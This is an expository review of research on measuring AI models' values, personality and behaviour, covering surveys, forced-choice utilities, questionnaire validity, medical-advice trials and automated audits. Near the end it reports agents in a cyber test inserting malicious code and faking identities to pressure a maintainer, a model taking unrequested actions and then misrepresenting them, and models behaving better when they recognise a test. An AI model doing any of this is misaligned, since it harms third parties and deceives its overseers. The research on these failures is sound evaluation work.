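Gemini 2.5 Pro is far from the average person, but Hunyuan 7B and Doubao 1.5 are about as close to the average person as people usually are to each other.

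The same figures are evidence against a single narrow core of AI values. Hunyuan 7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro must be at least 1.1 apart, because one is 0.41 from the human average and the other 1.51. The largest distance between any two national groups was 0.484, so if both figures use the same scale, as they appear to, the two models' average values differ more than those of any two of those groups.

Response bias, which accounted for most of the differences between models on Meyer and colleagues' personality tests, could also explain some of the shift and some of the scatter here. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how much survey format matters by giving five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changing only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or with text. The answers often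 shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Telling a model which country to portray doesn't reliably make its answers vary as much as people's do across countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' scores for different countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale, while the real countries' scores differed markedly. The models could also have produced this result by tending to choose middle options.

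Developers' choices evidently affect a model's average answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards human values, but moved earlier Llama models in a rather different direction. Answers also became more tightly clustered from one generation to the next, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. The text a model learns from may make human values available to it, as Carlsmith argues, but further training seems to strongly affect which of them it expresses.

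### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Different models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

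The researchers measured similarity with software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. But without human answers to the same requests, it is hard to know whether these figures are high. The researchers compared them with randomly paired answers, which scored 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request will be more alike than that.

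Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) added human answers in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. At least three people answered each of 390 requests in 13 languages, and 23 open models answered each request 50 times.

| Source of two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model twice | 0.86 |
| Two different models | 0.75 |
| Two different people | 0.66 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike. That result may reflect the models' weaker Basque rather than greater originality. The smallest models often wrote incoherent text outside English, which makes answers look diverse, and models' answers were generally less uniform in languages they were less competent in.

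Length could explain part of the difference, because the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, answers from the same model were still much more alike than answers from different people. They didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.66 is less certain.

These studies support the claim that models vary less than people, but they are only indirect evidence about values, since two people with opposite politics could both compare time to a river.

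### Utilities from forced choices

Surveys borrow their questions from research on people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked 23 models to choose between outcomes, without deciding in advance which values to look for. The 500 outcomes they wrote included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

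They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Choices are noisy, so in their statistical model each outcome has an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the first outcome 76% of the time. The analyst looks for the utilities that best reproduce the model's choices, then checks whether they predict choices left out of the calculation.

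These predictions improved as models became more capable. The choices also became more coherent, in that models less often preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, while the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

Coherence alone is weak evidence that an AI system's values are rich or human-like. Much of it could come from choices with an obvious answer, such as whether to save a life or avoid losing some money. A single crude rule can also produce perfectly consistent choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played a student and chose by price alone, which made it completely predictable even though it wasn't weighing price against anything else.

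Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Part of this convergence may only reflect less noise in the measurements. If two models had identical preferences but half the variation in each one's measured utilities were noise, those utilities would correlate at 0.5, or at 0.9 if noise were a tenth of the variation. Mazeika and colleagues also didn't ask people to compare the 500 outcomes, so their results show that models were becoming more like one another, but not that they vary less than people do.

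Some of the results look human. Like many people's choices, GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the start of a delay matters most. When Llama 3.3 70B answered as various American politicians, it expressed nearly identical utilities as two left-wing politicians but very different ones as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. As with the everyday requests, a model can express a much wider range of preferences when asked to.

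### How ten American lives came to equal one Japanese life

The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate this, the researchers fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives saved, a is how strongly the model's preferences depend on N, and b is how strongly they favour a given country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives saved at which their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both, the exchange rate is e^(gap / a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b.

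Very different preferences can therefore give the same rate. In the invented cases below, σ is 1 throughout.

| How much the number matters (a) | Gap in b | Exchange rate | One Japanese life chosen over one American life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 to 1 | 95% of the time |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 10 to 1 | 56% of the time |

The first model strongly favours Japan. The second is nearly indifferent between the countries, but also between one life and ten. A headline about trading ten lives for one would badly mislead readers about the second model, because its main peculiarity is that the number of lives hardly affects its choices.

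### Changing the order, the wording and the options

The order of the options affects some models' choices. In the study of willingness to pay, Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, and Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which keeps answering "A" when the options are swapped is expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between a car and $3,000, but in both orders it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

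This explanation is convincing for GPT-4o's choice between the car and the money, but much less so for a model that picks the first option every time, because averaging can't distinguish indifference from a failure to consider the question. Adding an "indifferent" option would be more direct. When Khan and colleagues did this, the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate.

Restricting the number of options can also affect people's answers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that people and models both changed which values they favoured when a moral dilemma offered four courses of action instead of two. When giving advice, both groups chose options associated with wisdom more often and respect less often, but models moved away from those associated with freedom much more sharply than people did. So people and models that agree when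 given two options might disagree when given more.

Wording matters most for the exchange rates. The original question was which of two states of the world the model would prefer, and a model could take this to mean which piece of news it would rather hear. On that reading, choosing one group of patients doesn't mean that the other group dies. When the prompt in an informal rerun of the released code spelled out that one group would live and the other would die, the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. The exchange rates also move much closer to one-to-one when models reason before choosing.

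Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held after translation into other languages and with typing errors, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated programming text. But none of these changes gave the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models could reason briefly before answering.

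The order of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events such as nuclear war were the most stable, and outcomes about animals, human lives and the model itself were among the least stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Between two contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

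Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, not as a number of lives, so these factors don't give a margin of error for the ten-to-one figure. The factors do show that a model's ranking is much more reliable than the size of its trade-offs.

A second experiment, on preferences among 15 countries, supports this. Changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, both overall and for Llama 3.3 70B alone. For Llama, rewording the question did so in 10% of comparisons and changing the temperature in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. All five models' preferences shifted towards poorer countries when they were writing a video script and towards richer ones when they had no task, so a test without a task doesn't give a neutral baseline.

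The results from Trhlik and colleagues undermine the idea that a model has one fixed set of trade-offs. They don't show that models are less consistent than people, because the study had no human comparison group and people also express different views in a school essay than on Reddit.

The finding that models have coherent preferences has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But promising a model an outcome it had ranked highly didn't lead it to write better essays or translations. One can reasonably accept that models rank outcomes consistently without accepting that they want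 those outcomes as people do.

### Dimensions that human surveys leave out

The evidence is weakest for the third claim, that models vary along dimensions people don't. Both survey comparisons placed models on scales developed to describe people. The scale from traditional to secular values exists because it separates human respondents well. If models differed from one another mainly in some other way, these scales might not show it.

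Mazeika and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues did include outcomes with no close human equivalent, such as preventing a shutdown or a change to the model's values. Two Llama models and a Qwen model ranked the outcomes about themselves in the same order in every context, but the Mistral model's rankings in two contexts correlated at only 0.40. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. No survey designed for people would pick up these differences, but five models are too few to show whether the differences belong to a stable dimension.

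Trhlik and colleagues also looked at which countries received similar preferences from the models. The resulting groups didn't reliably follow language, region or politics, and one included both Switzerland and Nigeria. The models' preferences may vary along a dimension that people's don't, but the groups changed from one context to the next, and nobody asked people to make the same comparisons.

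A better candidate is how readily models claim feelings and bodily sensations. Plisiecki and colleagues found that this was the main difference between models, though response bias may explain part of it. People vary in how they describe their inner lives, but they rarely disagree about whether they have them.

Researchers could test the third claim properly by asking several hundred people, and as many distinct models as possible, to choose between the same pairs of outcomes, with each pair shown in both orders and indifference allowed as an answer. They could then identify the main dimensions of disagreement in each group and check whether those that separate models also separate people. The test would cover only outcomes the researchers thought to include, so finding unknown preferences also requires methods that don't start from a fixed list.

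## Do test scores predict what a model does in other situations?

An employer might notice that applicants who do well on a certain puzzle become good programmers. She could use the puzzle in hiring without knowing what ability it measures, because its scores have predictive validity, meaning they predict behaviour outside the test. Similarly, if scores on a questionnaire predicted which models would flatter users or give biased advice, developers could use it without settling the disputes over whether models have personality traits or values.

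The usual measure is the correlation r between scores and behaviour. If both follow bell curves, the chance that the higher scorer of two test-takers also shows more of the behaviour is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as a coin toss. The correlation of 0.38 between people's personality questionnaires and their social media posts gives 62%. People's questionnaire answers also predict their behavior only modestly, so it would be unfair to expect a model's answers to predict its behavior almost perfectly.

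### Sexism, racism and moral advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung and colleagues gave 17 models three questionnaires and paired each questionnaire with a task people give chatbots. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities, and the researchers checked whether the models sent white users to better-off areas than Black users. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

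The models' answers were moderately reliable. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 150 people. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more. Only 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the racism questionnaire stayed the same, as did 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on sexism.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (r = 0.47). But with only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.78, so the correlation is weak support for the tests.

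The test scores predicted behaviour poorly. Their correlations with behaviour in the tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of language that can count against women in hiring.

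Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Model size may also contribute to the negative correlation for racism. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire but show more bias in their housing advice. Larger models may be better at recognising statements they should reject and also know more about who lives in which neighbourhood. In that case the correlation would be weak evidence about attitudes, but anyone who chose a model by its questionnaire score would still be misled. The study used only one task for each trait, so other tasks could give different results.

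### Self-ratings and replies to real questions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) looked for links between 12 models' personality traits and their behaviour on tasks covering risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to side with the user). To test sycophancy, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

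These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers analysed each model separately, so the scores varied only between runs of the same model under different prompts and temperatures. If a model rates itself slightly more extraverted in one run, there is little reason to expect it to gamble more in another.

A second experiment is more convincing because telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness. It had almost no effect on their sycophancy. Serapio-García and colleagues had found that character prompts changed both models' questionnaire answers and the social media posts they wrote. The two results are compatible, since writing a post as an anxious person is close to describing oneself as anxious, while giving in to a user's opinion is a different task.

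The largest Qwen model was a partial exception. Its links between traits and behaviour were in the same direction as in people 82% of the time, significantly more often than chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, which could be due to chance.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a measure closer to everyday chatbot use. They took 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for instance, if people who placed more value on benevolence tended to rate the reply as closer to their own thinking.

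The researchers calculated how likely each of eight open models was to generate each reply. A model's score for a value was

score = average of log P(reply | query)

over the replies that expressed the value. They ranked the values by this score and compared the ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire answers. They did the same for personality traits.

| | Rank correlation between two questionnaires | Rank correlation between questionnaire and replies |
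|---|---|---|
| Ten basic values | 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Big Five traits | 0.77 | 0.11 to 0.26 |

Unlike most work in this area, the study compared models with people. People's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they would identify with, so the low correlations in models don't arise simply because the questionnaires and the replies are about different things.

Models may answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what an item is about. Song and colleagues asked models which trait or value an item measured. The models scored 0.69 to 0.83 on questionnaire items, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 on the replies. The researchers then disguised the items, for example by replacing "Is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. The trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's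 answers to the original personality questionnaire and 24% after the rewriting, compared with 9% expected by chance. The drop was smaller and less certain for values.

The questionnaires may also have correlated poorly with the replies because the average probability of replies expressing a value contains little information about values. Replies that expressed the same value were no more alike in probability than replies grouped at random, so no questionnaire could predict their average well. The models may have had no consistent leaning for a questionnaire to measure. The probability of an exact reply also depends on its length and wording, though adjusting for length did not close the gap between questionnaires and replies.

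Test scores were also weak predictors in other studies. *GYROval* reviews research that found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between models' values and their ratings of matching actions, and below 0.3 between values and choices in a donation task. In another study it reviews, models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median rank correlation of 0.04 with how the same models completed stories about everyday situations.

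### Are borrowed human traits to blame?

All these studies used traits or values that psychologists had defined for people. Models could be good at describing themselves but differ in ways that human questionnaires don't cover. Contreras tested this explanation with his 300 items about things chatbots do.

He began with 12 kinds of behaviour that researchers had seen vary between models, such as flattering users. For each, he wrote 20 statements to rate on a five-point scale, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses. The 25 models gave each answer in a new conversation. He found five factors, which drew on 100 of the 240 statements. None of the factors closely matched a Big Five trait.

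To measure behaviour, he gave each model 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five factors. Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated all the responses except those from its own developer's models.

| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of AI ratings with human ratings |
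|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.09 means that the higher-scoring of two models would show more of the behaviour about 53% of the time.

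Unreliable human ratings can't explain this. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the maximum possible correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness is the clearest case because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the AI ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

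Verbosity is the only factor for which self-report seems to predict behaviour, though this is uncertain. The interval for the correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The verbosity scale also kept few reverse-keyed items, so it does little to control for response bias. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

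AI ratings can make self-reports look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would conclude that it worked. This result comes from one of several statistical tests, with a p-value of 0.04, so it doesn't establish that AI judges have this problem, but it is a reason to include human raters.

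The study gives good evidence that replacing human traits with chatbot behaviours is not enough to close the gap. The choice of traits may still be part of the problem, however. The items came from research on behaviour, but the five factors came from how models answered the items. Those factors may capture the main differences in how models describe themselves, while the models' behaviour differs in other ways. Researchers could test this by first finding factors in the 2,500 responses and then writing items about them.

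The question format may also be part of the problem. The models' rankings on statements about a behaviour were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same behaviour, with an average correlation of −0.07, so at least one of the two sets of questions must be a poor guide to that behaviour.

### Agents that attacked real targets

A model's answers to questions about an action may also differ from what it does as an agent with internet access. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into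 an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with the safety filters turned off. Their attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no real harm. The incident involved only two challenges and the filters were off, so it can't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use.

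Asking the models whether such an attack is harmful might not have predicted the behaviour, because a model could say yes and still attack. Testers could check this by asking the same models and comparing their answers with what the agents did.

### How much evidence does a claim need?

Lin offers a constructive answer to these failures in the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*. His dual-validity framework combines two kinds of checks. Psychometric checks concern what a score means, and causal checks concern whether a change in the prompt really caused a change in behaviour for the reason the researcher gives. The evidence a researcher needs grows with the claim:

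| Use of the model | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It sorts reviews correctly | Accuracy that holds up when the prompt changes |
| Describing its behaviour | It is conscientious | Also reliable scores that relate to behaviour as the trait should |
| Simulating people | It answers as voters would | Also a match with human data that survives rewording |
| Explaining human thought | It reasons as people do | Also evidence about its internal processes |

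The causal checks matter because a prompt can change more than the researcher intends. In one study that Lin describes, researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8 and asked a model whether a customer would buy it. Over part of that range, the model's predicted sales rose with the price, apparently because it inferred that competitors' prices were higher too. When the researchers told the model that the price was part of an experiment, it produced a normal demand curve, though that information could also change how it simulated the customer.

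Lin also recommends replacing human traits with what he calls computational analogs. These keep the role a trait plays in a theory without assuming that it works as it does in people. For example, a researcher could measure how well a model keeps to a goal or a format over a long task, instead of looking for self-discipline.

Some measures of this kind do predict behaviour. Lin cites the Core Sentiment Inventory, which estimates how positive or negative a model is from its associations with 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model wrote. However, the test and the behaviour are very similar, since both concern the emotional tone of words, so the result doesn't suggest that an equally short test could predict biased hiring advice or an attack on a stranger's software.

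*GYROval* cites Lin's framework as a theoretical basis for measuring constructs in models. The ranking of its 20 models from traditional to secular stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the topic or the role the model played, even where the scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. This supports saying that one model leans more secular than another on such scenarios. The researchers didn't compare the scores with any behaviour outside the test, so the results can't yet be used to predict what either model will do elsewhere.

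Lin's framework sets no minimum correlation, and no single minimum would make sense for every use. A test that predicts behavior weakly may be enough for choosing a writing assistant, but a hospital needs a test that predicts it much better.

### What people infer from a model's successes

Exams have right answers, so self-description is less of a problem, but someone still has to decide what a good result implies about other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make that decision. The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. "Human generalisation function" is their term for the rule by which people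 move from one answer to expectations about others.

For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were fairly predictable from the text. A small language model trained on the judgements estimated that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

These expectations affect how well a model performs in practice, because people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

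performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of its use that people give to question x, and t is 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, whereas here they depend on what people think the model can do.

A more capable model can make more mistakes in use if people trust it with questions it can't answer. Suppose that Model A can answer only arithmetic questions, while Model B can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but not on the simpler single-variable kind. Users notice that A is limited and give it only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. They see B solve hard calculus problems and give it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects, so it gets a third of them wrong.

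A student who can do multivariable calculus can almost always do single-variable calculus, so the users' inference is reasonable for people. Potemkins would mislead users in the same way, because the model answers questions that would prove a person understood a concept, then fails to apply it. In one of the study's examples, Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, then failed at basic arithmetic.

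Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When the scoring penalised misplaced trust 99 times as heavily as it rewarded justified trust, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first (0.392).

The gap is tiny, though. With such a heavy penalty, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trusted a model on the questions it got wrong. Average trust on those questions works out to roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions and relied on the small language model's estimates of people's expectations, so the difference could easily be noise. The calculus example proves that a stronger model can do worse in use, but the 2024 data are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

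People's expectations and the models have probably both changed since then. Better information could also help users decide what to delegate. For example, ADeLe's ratings of what a question demands predict a model's success on unfamiliar tasks fairly well, and users could be shown such predictions.

### From medical exams to medical advice

Medicine allows a more direct comparison between exam results and practical use, because models now do very well on licensing exams and many people ask them about symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+,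 while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models. This makes it possible to see where performance is lost:

| A relevant condition was named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
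| The participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

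The second drop is larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The control group had 1.76 times these participants' odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models' limited ability partly explains why participants often chose the wrong course of action. Even when given the full scenario, the models picked the right one only 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used the models were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

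Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. A model's accuracy on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well people using that model did on the scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly.

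The study included only three models, all fairly strong on the exam questions and all old by now, so exam scores might still separate a hopeless medical model from a competent one. But the study does show that a passing score is a poor predictor of whether the public will be better off using the model. Earlier studies found something similar with professionals. Physicians who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

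Some of this is due to the models as well as their users. A doctor's job includes asking about symptoms that a patient hasn't mentioned and making the most urgent possibility clear. A written exam puts the relevant facts in the question, so it doesn't test either skill. Medical schools can rely on clinical training to teach those skills to people who pass, but a model that passes may not have had any equivalent.

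Simulated patients, which make it possible to test such skills without recruiting people, were poor substitutes for the real participants, whose omissions and misunderstandings caused much of the trouble. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, the results were better than those with real people, varied differently, and were only weakly related to them.

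## How can researchers find AI behaviour that human tests would miss?

A test samples the behaviour its designers thought of, and they mostly think of things people do. The writers of a medical exam try to catch the mistakes medical students make. No exam checks whether a candidate will create fake identities to pressure a stranger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute saw agents try this while it was testing their skill at two hacking challenges.

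Researchers have also searched for unexpected behaviour by having models write the tests, building categories from models' own output, looking for statistical oddities and examining the networks themselves.

### Letting a model invent the tasks

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used a language model to invent tests. A "scientist" model writes tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can fill both roles.

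The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating the message "Hello, world!". In each round, the scientist sees a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks. It writes the family as a short program, with instructions, several examples and a scoring rule, then checks for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject. Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it isn't "interestingly new" compared with them. The subject attempts each remaining task repeatedly. Tasks it consistently solves enter the archive as capabilities, and tasks it consistently fails enter as failure modes.

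GPT-4o played both parts for 5,000 rounds, which cost about 10 cents per task. The search produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, including puzzles, debugging, advanced mathematics, creative writing and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online, but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. About 20% of its proposals were still new when the search ended.

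People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's answers, and the automatic judge agreed with them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 is 1 when the judge accepts exactly the answers that people accept, and it falls when the judge accepts bad answers or rejects good ones.) The judge accepted slightly too many answers, and it agreed with people less on tasks they rated very difficult.

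Two of the examples that Lu and colleagues print are doubtful. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise every word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left the dog in, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the steps literally would find no "dog" to replace, and its output would match GPT-4o's exactly. In the other example, presented as a success in spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had to identify a solid that looks from the front like a square with a triangle on top. It answered that this was a square pyramid, which from the front looks like only a triangle. A search for surprising results will also pick up ambiguous tasks and marking errors, because those look surprising too.

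The findings also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, the search found 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, including quantum-inspired biology and a language for a species that communicates by echoes. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. They also report that repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist gave similar collections of tasks. They suggest that such a collection could serve as a stable "signature" of a model's capabilities, but it could equally reflect the kinds of task that GPT-4o tends to propose as the scientist.

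### Investigator models

All of these tasks were single written questions. Some behaviour appears only in a longer exchange, or when a model has tools and an opportunity to misuse them. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor model to create such situations. A person writes a short description of a scenario. The auditor then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests.

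For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every model, and three judges scored each model's 362 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for often taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. A questionnaire would probably not reveal this, because the model has to act before it can misrepresent what it did.

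Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results of any of its models so far on its automated audit, and that Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than one of the Opus models on overall misaligned behaviour. Researchers can use such scores to track known problems from one model to the next, but a good average doesn't show that the audit would have found an unfamiliar problem.

Audits have also grown. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, gives 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of the situations sampled, the chance that n independent conversations will show it at least once is

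P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| How often the behaviour occurs | 362 conversations | 2,300 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 21% |

The real chances are lower, because about two conversations come from each scenario and these aren't independent. The bigger problem is that p refers only to situations like those in the scenarios. If a behaviour never occurs in situations that the writers thought of, p is zero, and no number of conversations will reveal it. Anthropic advises writers to brainstorm widely, draw on real incidents and include situations that may matter only for future models. This produces more scenarios, and stranger ones, but people still have to think of them.

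Models can also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic tried to prevent this by rewriting the scenarios and by adding a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. The researchers don't know how much the changes reduced unvoiced suspicions. Several models also took less initiative in the more realistic scenarios. Anthropic's explanation is that some models missed the opportunities for bad behaviour because the scenarios now buried them among mundane details. A fall in bad behaviour after such a change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is safer.

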